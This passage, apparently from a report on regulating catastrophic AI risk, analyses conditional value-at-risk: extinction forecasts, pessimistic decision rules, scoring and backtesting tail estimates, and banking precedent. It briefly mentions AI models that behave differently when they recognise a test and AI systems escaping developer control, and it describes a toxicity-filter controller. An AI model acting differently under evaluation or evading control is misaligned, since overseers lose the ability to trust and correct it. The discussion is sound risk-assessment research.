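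| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models | September 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2100 | 12.3% |
| 241 AI models | November 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |

The tournament's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, because forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT's release. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk assuming that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Some of the original optimism therefore came from doubt that AI would advance so far, and progress since 2022 has made that doubt harder to justify.

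The 2026 expert figure of 5% is for a catastrophe, not specifically for extinction. In the tournament, the experts thought a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it nearly six times as likely. If similar ratios still held, 5% would correspond to about 1% for extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the same panel's median for 2100 is 2% if AI advances slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it advances rapidly.

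Individual researchers have given much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts extinction above 10% within a decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50%, with no date.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

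Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives a probability of at least 10%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These people chose to speak publicly about the danger, so they are a poor sample of the field.

Wording also makes these estimates less reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes a 25% estimate of human extinction to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as giving a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include a disaster that people survive. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave answers nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of other unlikely events.

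The AI models' answers vary far less than people's. The middle 90% of model answers in Kauk's study ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% of researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models probably repeat published human opinion. Adding 241 such answers to the human ones would mostly count the same opinions again.

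### What CVaR does to a disagreement

When extinction is the only danger, a CVaR chooser in effect treats a chance of p as p/t, up to a maximum of 100%. At the 95% level, an estimate of 0.4% counts as 8% and an estimate of 3% counts as 60%. With the tournament's unrounded figures:

| Tail level | 0.38% counts as | 3% counts as | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pessimism | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 |
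| 90% | 3.8% | 30% | 26 |
| 95% | 7.6% | 60% | 52 |
| 97% | 12.7% | 100% | 87 |
| 99% | 38% | 100% | 62 |
| 99.62% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Up to the 97% level, the experts' figure stays 7.9 times the superforecasters', so CVaR scales up the disagreement without settling it. Beyond that level, the experts' figure cannot rise further while the superforecasters' still does, so the gap closes. The two figures become equal only when both treat extinction as certain, and by then the original estimates no longer affect the result.

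A superforecaster using CVaR at about the 87% level would act like a risk-neutral expert, because dividing the superforecaster's 0.38% probability by the tail mass of 12.7% gives the expert's 3%. An observer therefore cannot tell from an official's choices alone whether the official is cautious or has a gloomier forecast.

CVaR can still produce agreement about particular decisions, though it moves the dispute to precautions that impose larger losses. Suppose a precaution eliminates the risk of extinction but imposes a guaranteed loss of 2. A neutral superforecaster would refuse it, since it prevents an expected loss of only 0.38, and a neutral expert would accept it. At the 95% level, both would accept it. If the guaranteed loss were 20, both would refuse if neutral, but at the 95% level the expert would accept and the superforecaster would refuse.

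This much pessimism also has a drawback, because a superforecaster using conditional value-at-risk at the 95% level would accept a guaranteed but recoverable catastrophe, with a loss of 5, to eliminate a risk of extinction that they put at one in 263.

The same multiplication applies to mistakes. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, bound the damage when an estimated distribution is wrong. Suppose the true chance of exceeding any given loss is at most ε above the estimate, and ε is smaller than t. On a scale that ends at 100, the true CVaR is then at most

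(ε/t) × 100 + (1 − ε/t) × (estimated CVaR at tail mass t − ε)

If the estimated chance of extinction is 0.4% and could be one percentage point too low, the bound is 28 at the 95% level, compared with an estimated CVaR of 8. If ε is as large as t, the bound is 100, so an error of one percentage point makes it uninformative at the 99% level, and the best-known estimates differ by more than that.

### Known odds and disputed odds

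Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from ambiguity, where they do not. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the urn with known contents, whether red or black pays out. No single probability of drawing red from the other urn can explain this, because red and black would each need less than an even chance, and their chances must add up to one.

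Extinction from AI is like a draw from the urn with unknown contents, and a regulator can be pessimistic about it in two ways. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 0.4%, another puts it at 10%, and the regulator weights them equally.

| Method | Calculation | Extinction counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Average the forecasts | (0.4% + 10%)/2 | 5.2% |
| Average the worst half of the forecasters | 10% | 10% |
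| Average the forecasts, then apply CVaR with a 10% tail | 5.2%/0.1 | 52% |
| Apply CVaR with a 10% tail to each forecast, then take the worst half | 10%/0.1 | 100% |

CVaR applied to the averaged forecast gives 52% whether the forecasters disagree like this or all agree on 5.2%, because it accounts for the chance of a bad outcome but not for disagreement about that chance. Averaging the estimates of the most pessimistic half of the forecasters gives 10% when they disagree like this and 5.2% when they agree. This average cannot exceed the highest estimate any forecaster gives.

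Averaging across the most pessimistic forecasters is the better choice for a regulator whose main worry is that the optimists are wrong, because it leaves well-established probabilities unchanged and raises only disputed ones. But the result depends on whom the regulator asks. Using the two medians from the 2022 tournament would give 3%. In the 2023 survey, the most worried 5% of researchers, about 66 people, all gave estimates of roughly 70% or more, so their average would be at least that high. Applying CVaR to that survey's average of 16.2% works no better, because it treats extinction or disempowerment as certain at every level above about 84%.

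Simeone describes two approaches for an agent that does not know its environment. It can prepare for the worst case over a set of plausible distributions, called a credal set, or average over the possibilities by Bayesian inference. In Simeone's account, the agent uses past observations for both. Nobody has observed extinction by AI, so a regulator has to build the credal set by deciding which forecasters to take seriously.

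### Other pessimistic rules

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the maxmin rule in 1989. The chooser scores each plan by its worst expected result over a set of probabilities and picks the plan with the best score. In its dual form, CVaR is a maxmin rule whose set is derived mechanically from one forecast. At the 95% level, the set derived from a superforecaster's forecast contains every chance of extinction from 0 to 7.6%. The maxmin rule also allows a set made of forecasts that people actually hold.

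The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed multiplier preferences, in which the pessimist may choose any probabilities but pays a penalty for departing from the original forecast. The penalty is a constant k times the relative entropy,

D(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

which is zero when q and p are equal and grows as they diverge. Rockafellar shows that this penalty leads to k log E[exp(L/k)], the formula given earlier as an alternative to positive homogeneity. Amir Ahmadi-Javid's entropic value-at-risk, from 2012, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on D.

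The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a different approach in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her risk-weighted expected utility starts with the worst outcome and adds the improvement from each better one, weighted by r(P). Here P is the chance of doing at least that well, and the function r reflects attitude to risk. A cautious person might use r(P) = P², which gives a 50% chance of an improvement a weight of 25%. Losses are easier to handle with the matching weight on bad outcomes, w(P) = 1 − r(1 − P), where P is now the chance of doing at least that badly.

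| Rule | Score of a plan (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| CVaR | highest E_q(L) with every qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/t |
| Maxmin | highest E_q(L) over a chosen set of q |
| Multiplier | highest value of E_q(L) − k·D(q‖p) |
| Entropic VaR | highest E_q(L) with D(q‖p) ≤ log(1/t) |
| Risk-weighted | 5·w(P(L ≥ 5)) + 95·w(P(L = 100)) |

The risk-weighted formula applies to the worked example's scale of 0, 5 and 100. It becomes CVaR when w(P) = min(P/t, 1). In practice, the rules differ greatly in strength.

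| Rule | 0.38% chance of extinction | 3% chance of extinction | Plan A | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.38 | 3 | 0.145 | 0.25 |
| Risk-weighted, r(P) = P² | 0.76 | 5.9 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| CVaR at 95% | 7.6 | 60 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Multiplier, k = 20 | 8.9 | 33.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Entropic VaR at 95% | 65 | 93 | 53.4 | 48.6 |

The risk-weighted rule with r(P) = P² roughly doubles small probabilities and changes little else. The two rules based on relative entropy narrow the disagreement between forecasters. The experts' score is 7.9 times the superforecasters' under CVaR, 3.8 times under the multiplier rule and 1.4 times under entropic VaR. Multiplying a very small probability by a large factor adds only modestly to relative entropy, so the lower estimate rises proportionally more. The scores move closer only because these rules give less weight to what either group believes.

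These scores omit maxmin because it requires a second forecast. If another forecaster thought extinction ten times as likely under both plans, but gave the same chances of recoverable catastrophe, the worst expected losses would be 1.045 for A and 0.70 for C. The maxmin rule would then choose C, while someone who trusted the original forecast and minimised expected loss would choose A. The regulator can name the disputed estimate that changed this decision, whereas with CVaR they could only point to a tail level.

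### Zeros, double counting and the independence axiom

CVaR multiplies the probabilities of the worst outcomes, so if a forecast gives extinction zero probability, it remains zero even at the 99.9% level. This matters because at least one in 20 researchers in the 2023 survey answered zero or very close to it, and because a forecast may omit a disaster that nobody has imagined. The multiplier rule, entropic VaR and Buchak's rule have the same limitation.

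A regulator can correct for outcomes the forecast leaves out by reserving a small probability for them. A reserve of 0.1% for unforeseen extinction would count as 2% at the 95% level. Averaging several forecasters' estimates also helps, because the average is positive if any one estimate is. But both remedies come from outside CVaR, and the reserve is a guess that CVaR multiplies by 20.

Another danger is that pessimism accumulates. A forecaster may raise an estimate to be safe, an adviser may give extra weight to the most worried experts, and the regulator may then apply CVaR. In the earlier example, combining pessimism about forecasters with pessimism about outcomes turned an average of 5.2% into certainty. Regulators could avoid this by asking forecasters for their honest best estimates, averaging them neutrally and applying caution once, openly. This works only if forecasters cooperate,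 which is hard to check because nobody can score forecasts of extinction for decades, if ever.

The most theoretical objection is that CVaR violates the independence axiom of expected-utility theory. The axiom requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when both gambles have the same chance of taking place and the same outcome otherwise. At the 99% level, a recoverable catastrophe that is sure to happen scores 5 and a 1% chance of extinction scores 100, so a CVaR chooser prefers the recoverable catastrophe. Now suppose that either danger arises only if an event with a 1% chance happens first. The recoverable catastrophe still scores 5, but extinction now has a 0.01% chance and scores 1, so the chooser prefers the risk of extinction.

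A regulator who reasons this way would plan to risk extinction and then abandon the plan if the event occurred. This is another form of the inconsistent-review problem. One answer is to commit to the original plan, though few governments could be held to a promise to risk extinction.

Buchak argues that such preferences are rational because people may reasonably care about features of a whole gamble, such as how bad its worst outcomes are, as well as about each outcome separately. Many people also break the axiom in a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953, which shows that the preference is common but not that it is rational. Accepting Buchak's defence may have unwelcome consequences, because Richard Pettigrew's argument that very risk-averse people should prefer extinction relies on her rule.

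A probability cap also breaks the axiom, as Arzac's example of a coin toss between portfolios showed, so the objection is not a reason to return to one.

Anyone who wants to be pessimistic and keep the axiom can use the multiplier rule. It ranks plans by the average of exp(L/k), which is expected loss with a steeper severity scale. With k = 20, extinction becomes about 519 times as bad as a recoverable catastrophe instead of 20 times. A regulator could get the same ranking by writing 519 into the severity scale directly, so that other people could see and dispute the figure.

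## Whether estimates of the tail can be checked

A regulator whose forecasters disagree by a factor of a hundred would like to score them and trust the ones who do best. This requires a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if, under some scoring rule, forecasters get their lowest average penalty only by reporting it truthfully. VaR is elicitable under mild conditions but CVaR is not, which for a few years seemed a serious objection to CVaR.

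### Scoring rules for means and quantiles

For a mean, squared error works. The penalty is (x − y)², where x is the forecast and y is the outcome. A probability is a mean too, the average of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports x expects a penalty of

p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

which is lowest when x = p.

For VaR at the 99% level, the penalty is 0.99 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.01 for each unit by which it falls below. Raising the forecast slightly therefore lowers the penalty by 0.99 per unit if the loss turns out larger than the forecast and raises it by 0.01 per unit if it doesn't. These effects balance on average when the chance of a larger loss is 1%, so forecasting the VaR minimizes the expected penalty.

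A scoring rule has to match the quantity being forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew how the prices arose forecast the true mean each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error rewards reporting the median. The optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast.

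### Why CVaR has no scoring rule of its own

Gneiting proved that no scoring rule elicits CVaR if forecasters may face any distribution with a finite list of outcomes. In outline:

1. Suppose some rule made CVaR the best report, and take two distributions with the same CVaR.
2. That shared figure gives the lowest expected penalty under each of them.
3. If a coin toss decides between the distributions, the expected penalty of any report is the average of its two expected penalties. The shared figure is therefore still the best report.
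4. So the mixture would need to have the same CVaR as its two parts.

When two possible situations have the same CVaR, the CVaR calculated before anyone knows which will arise is often different. For the plan described earlier, with two possible situations at its next review, CVaR at the 99% level is 14.5 in both situations but 16.6 beforehand. A rule that rewarded honest reports in each situation would therefore also reward reporting 14.5 today, when the correct figure is 16.6.

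*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* concluded that "it remains unclear how one might assess and compare CVaR forecasts". *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) states that, for any quantity of this kind, the forecast that minimises the expected error is not always the true value, whichever error measure a supervisor chooses.

### Scoring VaR and CVaR together

One way out is to proceed in two steps. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that CVaR becomes elicitable once VaR is known, so a supervisor can judge the VaR forecast first and the CVaR forecast afterwards. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, went further and proved that a single rule can score both numbers at once. One member of their family of rules, rewritten for positive losses, gives a forecaster who reports v for VaR and e for CVaR the penalty

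log e + (1/e) × [v + (L − v)⁺/(1 − α)]

The square brackets contain the expression from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Its average is smallest when v is the VaR, and that smallest average is the CVaR. For a given average m, the function log e + m/e is lowest at e = m, so the forecaster also does best by reporting the true CVaR. For Plan C at the 99% level:

| Reported VaR | Reported CVaR | Expected penalty |
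|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.75 (both true) | 3.28 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.56 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.48 |
| 0 | 9.75 | 4.84 |

The coin-toss argument doesn't apply to this rule. The two situations in the example have different VaRs, 5 and 0, so no single pair of numbers is the best report in both.

Fissler and Ziegel require each distribution to have only one possible VaR. Plan A doesn't meet that condition, because its chance of no catastrophe is exactly 99%, so any v from 0 to 5 gets the same expected penalty. The rule still elicits Plan A's CVaR correctly. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) notes that critics had cited CVaR's lack of its own scoring rule as a reason to prefer VaR, and says the joint result removed that objection.

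### Testing a bank's forecasts

A supervisor who only wants to know whether one bank's forecasts are adequate can use a backtest, which compares past forecasts with the losses that followed. Acerbi and Székely (2014), in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, proposed three for CVaR, called elicitability irrelevant to the choice of a regulatory standard, and found their tests better at catching bad forecasts than the official VaR test. One of them works like this at the 97.5% level:

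1. Each day, the bank forecasts its VaR and CVaR for the next day.
2. After 250 trading days, the supervisor picks out the days when the loss exceeded the VaR forecast. Correct forecasts lead to 6.25 such days on average.
3. The supervisor divides each of those losses by that day's CVaR forecast, adds up the ratios and divides the total by 6.25.
4. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the test score. Correct forecasts score 0 on average, and a negative score means that large losses came too often, were too large, or both.
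5. Simulations show how far below 0 chance alone could take the score. For many distributions, a correct model falls below about −0.7 only 5% of the time.

Suppose the loss exceeded VaR on 10 days and averaged 1.1 times the CVaR forecast on those days. The score is 1 − (10 × 1.1)/6.25 = −0.76, and the bank fails. The tests generally need more stored data than a VaR backtest, but according to MSCI's *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, one of the three needs no more.

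*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) describes a simpler way to check CVaR estimates. An average of VaRs at several levels approximates CVaR, so the supervisor can check how often losses exceed each of those VaRs.

Newer tests let the supervisor stop at any time. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) complains that earlier CVaR tests often rely on restrictive models, work only for a sample size fixed in advance, or reach their stated error rate only in very large samples. It credits Wang, Wang and Ziegel with a method that avoids these faults, in which the supervisor in effect bets against the bank. The supervisor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and each day stakes a fraction λ of it, which multiplies the capital by

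1 − λ + λX, where X = (L − v)⁺ / [(1 − α)(e − v)]

If the VaR forecast v is right and the CVaR forecast e is not too low, X averages at most 1 and the supervisor can't expect to profit. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. With a VaR forecast of 10, a CVaR forecast of 12 and a stake of 2%, an ordinary day costs the supervisor 2% of the capital, while a loss of 15 almost triples it.

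This test needs the bank's VaR forecasts as well as its CVaR forecasts. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) removes the need for VaR forecasts while keeping the limit on false alarms. It does this by calculating the capital for every VaR and every set of model parameters that fit the assumptions, and counting only the smallest result.

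Passing any such test proves little about a model. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, simulated 250 days of returns whose average shifted daily. Traditional backtests tended to accept a crude model that ignored the shifts, even when a better model was available. Fissler and colleagues suggest scoring the bank's model against a standard one, and passing the bank only if its model is demonstrably better. This moves the burden of proof from the supervisor to the bank. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to show that their risk estimates beat standard ones, though only for incidents common enough to score.

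### Events too rare to score

The lack of a scoring rule for CVaR hardly matters in the worked example, because the scale has only a few severity classes. A regulator can ask forecasters for the probability of each class, score those probabilities with a proper scoring rule, and calculate CVaR from them. The severity assigned to each class is a value judgment that no outcome could confirm or refute.

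Estimates of the tail are hard to check because the events almost never happen. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p and the years are independent, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below p, n must be large enough to make that chance 5% or less.

| Yearly risk to rule out | Quiet years needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
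| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million |

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which few people expect of AI. Watching ten laboratories for 30 years would give 300 laboratory-years of data, but this would bound only the average risk per laboratory, and the combined risk from all ten could still be almost 10% a year.

A long record without human extinction is hard to use as evidence that the risk is low, because no one would be left to record an extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, though philosophers dispute whether it should change estimates of the risk.

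Scoring also gives forecasters little incentive to report their true beliefs when probabilities are small. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is 3% and faces a squared-error penalty of up to $1 million. Reporting 0.38% instead raises the expected penalty by only about $690, and that figure assumes the penalty could be collected after extinction. Since it could not, the forecaster would pay only if humanity survives, and a report of zero minimizes the penalty in that case.

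Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and co-authors proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Organisers can give out the rewards as soon as everyone has answered, without waiting for the event. The 2022 tournament on threats to human survival used this approach for its long-range questions. Forecasters have a reason to think carefully if they expect the others to do so too. But someone who believes the risk is 10% and expects the rest to say 0.4% earns more by predicting 0.4%, and forecasters who all make the same mistake are still rewarded.

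### Extrapolating from smaller failures

AI developers can test a model on thousands of queries before releasing it to users who will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to estimate what the larger number will bring out. The method has three stages:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour, even if it is far too small to show up in ordinary use.
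2. Convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line.
3. Fit the line to the few worst queries and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 produces it once in a thousand. The tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent of the probability, from −6 to −3. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase halves it again, which gives a probability of about 3% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 18% for the worst of 100,000.

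Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled. In their misuse tests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to fix a model before release. They are less useful for estimating the risk of extinction, because the method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that the model doesn't act differently when it recognises a test. The method also predicts a behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical, but not how often that behaviour would end in catastrophe.

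Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb extrapolate from historical disasters. Their method for losses with a known maximum H, which appeared earlier as a way to keep CVaR finite, stretches the scale so that H moves to infinity:

φ(Y) = M − H log[(H − Y)/(H − M)]

Here Y is a death toll and M is the smallest toll they count. The stretching barely changes tolls far below H. They fit a standard fat-tailed distribution to the stretched data, then undo the stretching to get a finite mean. For wars over the past two thousand years, they estimated a true mean toll at least three times the recorded average, because the largest possible wars have not happened. In 2020 they applied the method to 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years.

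This is a sensible correction to estimates of war risk taken directly from the historical record, but it can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction. The stretched scale puts the death of everyone at infinity, and the fitted distribution gives infinity a probability of zero. The method can estimate the chance of a war that kills 99% of people, but a regulator would have to add the chance of extinction separately.

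Near misses are more common than disasters, so regulators count them too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed reactor incidents since 1979 to find those that could have led to core damage, and it records any that had at least a one in a million chance of doing so. If an industry had 20 near misses in ten years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, the yearly risk was about 0.2%.

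Nearly all the information in that figure comes from the 1 in 1,000 chance that a near miss becomes a disaster. Without that number, 20 near misses with no disaster show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 14% of near misses become disasters. At two near misses a year, the yearly risk could still be up to 26%, the same limit that ten years without a disaster would give on their own. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster because they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for whatever would stop an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

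### Controlling losses that happen often

CVaR is easier to check when losses are frequent and visible. In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) used CVaR to limit toxic output from Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model. A filter blocks any response that a lightweight classifier scores above a toxicity threshold λ. A second classifier, which stands in for human raters, then scores the responses that got through, and the worst score is the loss R for that round. They aimed to keep the average of the worst 15% of losses at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

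After each round, the controller changes the filter by the rule

new λ = λ − 0.05 × [c + (R − c)⁺/0.15 − 0.1]

where c is a running estimate of the best cut-off in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. With c at 0.05, a harmless round raises λ by 0.0025, while a loss of 0.4 lowers it by 0.114. It takes about 46 harmless rounds to undo one bad one.

The controller kept CVaR close to 0.1 whether the mix of responses stayed the same, gradually became more toxic or changed erratically. A fixed threshold, set from the first 1,000 samples, blocked far more than it needed to. Chen and colleagues also proved that the realised CVaR exceeds its target by at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds, even if an adversary chooses the losses. The same method kept losses near their target through several crashes when applied to a portfolio of shares and government bonds from 1991 to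 2025.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the tail narrows. With the constants in the proof, ensuring an excess of at most 0.1 takes roughly 25,000 rounds for the worst 15% of losses and more than 600 million for the worst 1%. These are worst-case figures, and the experiments settled much sooner. But the controller tightens the filter in response to losses, so it offers no protection against a loss that ends the process.

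### How fragile the estimates are

A decision based on CVaR can be unstable even with plentiful data. Mulumudi and colleagues constructed a case with very fat-tailed losses where one of two options truly has the lower CVaR, yet changing a single observation can reverse the choice based on the data. The probability of drawing such a sample shrinks only as a power of the sample size. They also proved that if almost no probability lies near the boundary of the tail, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make that boundary jump.

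The result about fat tails does not apply directly to the worked example, because losses there have a maximum, but extinctions are rare enough to cause the same problem. If a regulator could observe 1,000 independent histories under Plan A and 1,000 under Plan C, A would produce one extinction on average and C would produce 0.5. C would show fewer extinctions than A in only 47% of these comparisons, the same number in 35%, and more in 18%. One extra extinction can change the estimated CVaR at the 99% level by 9.5, twice the true gap between the plans. The regulator would need about 18,000 histories of each plan to identify the safer one 95% of the time.

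The wide gaps between 0, 5 and 100 also leave no probability near the boundary of the tail. This is a bigger problem for VaR than for CVaR, because a slight rise in a probability can make VaR jump, while CVaR changes gradually.

A regulator might monitor what triggers losses instead of estimating the losses themselves. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system that stays safe while a parameter is below a critical value. The parameter could be the system's computing power or the intensity of attacks on it. Above the critical value, the system jumps to a new state and causes a loss. The main theorem equates the chance of a loss greater than y with the chance that the parameter exceeds the critical value by some margin, which shrinks to zero as y grows. For very large losses, limiting the chance of crossing the critical value would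 then be the same as limiting the tail.

The paper's own example contradicts this. In it, the loss grows as the parameter moves further past the critical value, and many crossings do only moderate harm. The model does support the weaker claim that the chance of any large loss is at most the chance of crossing, because no loss occurs without a crossing. This would justify a probability cap on crossings if anyone knew which parameter to watch and what its critical value was. Perrier offers no data on either.

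### Do uncheckable tails favour a probability cap?

Someone who accepts all this might still prefer the cruder rule, a probability cap, where knowledge is poor, because it requires only the chance of passing a threshold, while CVaR also requires the average loss beyond it. The argument has some force in banking, where losses beyond VaR are common enough to count and the most extreme ones are not. Fissler and Ziegel report that some researchers prefer VaR because estimates of it are more robust, while others doubt that the usual statistical notion of robustness suits risk measurement. That doubt is reasonable, because an estimate that stays the same when the worst recorded loss doubles is stable only in the sense that it does not depend on the size of that loss.

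For AI, the argument favours a cap only if the cap covers frequent events. A limit on incidents that injure 50 people could have a track record within a few years. A cap that distinguishes Plan A from Plan B has to cover extinction, and verifying a yearly cap of 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without an extinction. Checking a CVaR limit takes no more data than that, because on the three-outcome scale it often amounts to a cap on extinction, and both rules then depend on the same unchecked estimate of extinction probability.

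A finer severity scale would change this somewhat, because CVaR would then need a probability for each grade of harm in the tail. A set of caps at increasing levels of severity would need these probabilities too.

The regulator could still score developers on how well they forecast smaller incidents and give more weight to the extinction estimates of those who score well. This is better than treating every estimate alike, but how much better depends on whether smaller incidents and extinction have the same causes. A developer might accurately predict how often criminals will misuse its models but know almost nothing about whether a much more capable system would stay under control.

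## What banking's change from value-at-risk to expected shortfall shows

Banking offers the main precedent for replacing a probability cap with CVaR. In 1996, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common standards for supervisors from the main financial centres, based its rules for trading losses on VaR. It later replaced VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR. How relevant this precedent is to AI regulation depends on why the Committee made the change and what banks use the number for.

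### The rules from 1996 to 2019

The 1996 rules let a bank use its own model to calculate how much capital it needed against trading losses. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. According to the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), the bank calculated its VaR every day at the 99% level, for price moves over ten trading days, using at least one year of data. It had to hold capital equal to the larger of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the past 60 business days.

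Many commenters on the draft thought the multiplier of three was too high. The Committee replied that market movements often have fat tails, that the past may be a poor guide to the future, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. So it already knew that losses could far exceed VaR. But a multiplier raises every requirement in the same proportion, so two portfolios with equal VaRs needed equal capital even if one could lose ten times as much in a crash. A multiplier would not distinguish Plans A and B in the worked example either, since both have a VaR of 0 at the 99% level.

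The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) gives several reasons why banks' capital proved too small in the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Banks had estimated VaR from recent, calm markets. The rules had assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days, but in the crisis banks were stuck with many positions for much longer. Credit products caused heavy losses, although the prices of some had barely moved beforehand. According to the paper, the VaR rule also "incentivised banks to take on tail risk".

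Suppose a bank promises to cover a $100 million loss that has a 0.9% chance of happening. Ignoring the fee it earns, the bank has a VaR of zero at the 99% level, so the promise requires no capital, but its expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is $36 million.

In July 2009, the Basel Committee added a second VaR charge, based on a period of financial stress, while it worked on a fuller reform. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (May 2012) proposed expected shortfall, and the October 2013 paper settled on the 97.5% level. The Committee issued its final rule in January 2016, according to Finadium's *Down With VaR, Up With the Expected Shortfall Method*, and revised it in January 2019.

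This history supports the case against a probability cap. Basak and Shapiro had shown in theory that a VaR limit leaves the worst states unprotected, and supervisors reached a similar view after more than a decade's experience of such a rule. But in explaining the change, the Committee did not estimate how much extra tail risk banks took on because of VaR. Expected shortfall alone would not have prevented the losses either. If a product's price had barely moved, a model fitted to that price would also have produced a small expected shortfall. The Committee decided to stop banks from using their own models at all for securities built from pools of loans.

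### How much the choice of measure matters

For normally distributed losses with an average of zero, moving from VaR at the 99% level to expected shortfall at the 97.5% level makes almost no difference. If losses exceed z standard deviations with probability t, the VaR is z standard deviations, and the expected shortfall is the height of the standard bell curve at z divided by t. At the 97.5% level, t is 0.025, z is 1.96 and the height is 0.0584, so the expected shortfall is 0.0584/0.025 = 2.34 standard deviations. VaR at the 99% level is 2.33. The Committee intended the new level to capture broadly as much risk as the old one.

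Only fat tails separate the two measures. If the chance of a loss above x falls as 1/x^k, then

(expected shortfall at 97.5%) / (VaR at 99%) = k/(k − 1) × 2.5^(−1/k)

The ratio of expected shortfall to value-at-risk is 1.04 when the tail index k is 5, 1.11 when k is 3, and 1.63 when k is 1.5. A typical financial asset has a k between 3 and 5, so switching measures alone raises its risk figure by about 4% to 11%.

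Insurance supervisors use different measures. Over a one-year period, the European Union's Solvency II uses VaR at the 99.5% level, while the Swiss Solvency Test uses expected shortfall at the 99% level. The table applies these rules to normal losses and to the three imaginary plans. It includes the VaR that banks still use for default risk.

| Rule | Measure | Normal losses, in standard deviations | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
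|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, 1996 | VaR at 99% | 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Basel, current | Expected shortfall at 97.5% | 2.34 | 5.8 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Solvency II | VaR at 99.5% | 2.58 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Swiss Solvency Test | Expected shortfall at 99% | 2.67 | 14.5 | 90.5 | 9.75 |
| Basel, default risk | VaR at 99.9% | 3.09 | 5 | 100 | 5 |

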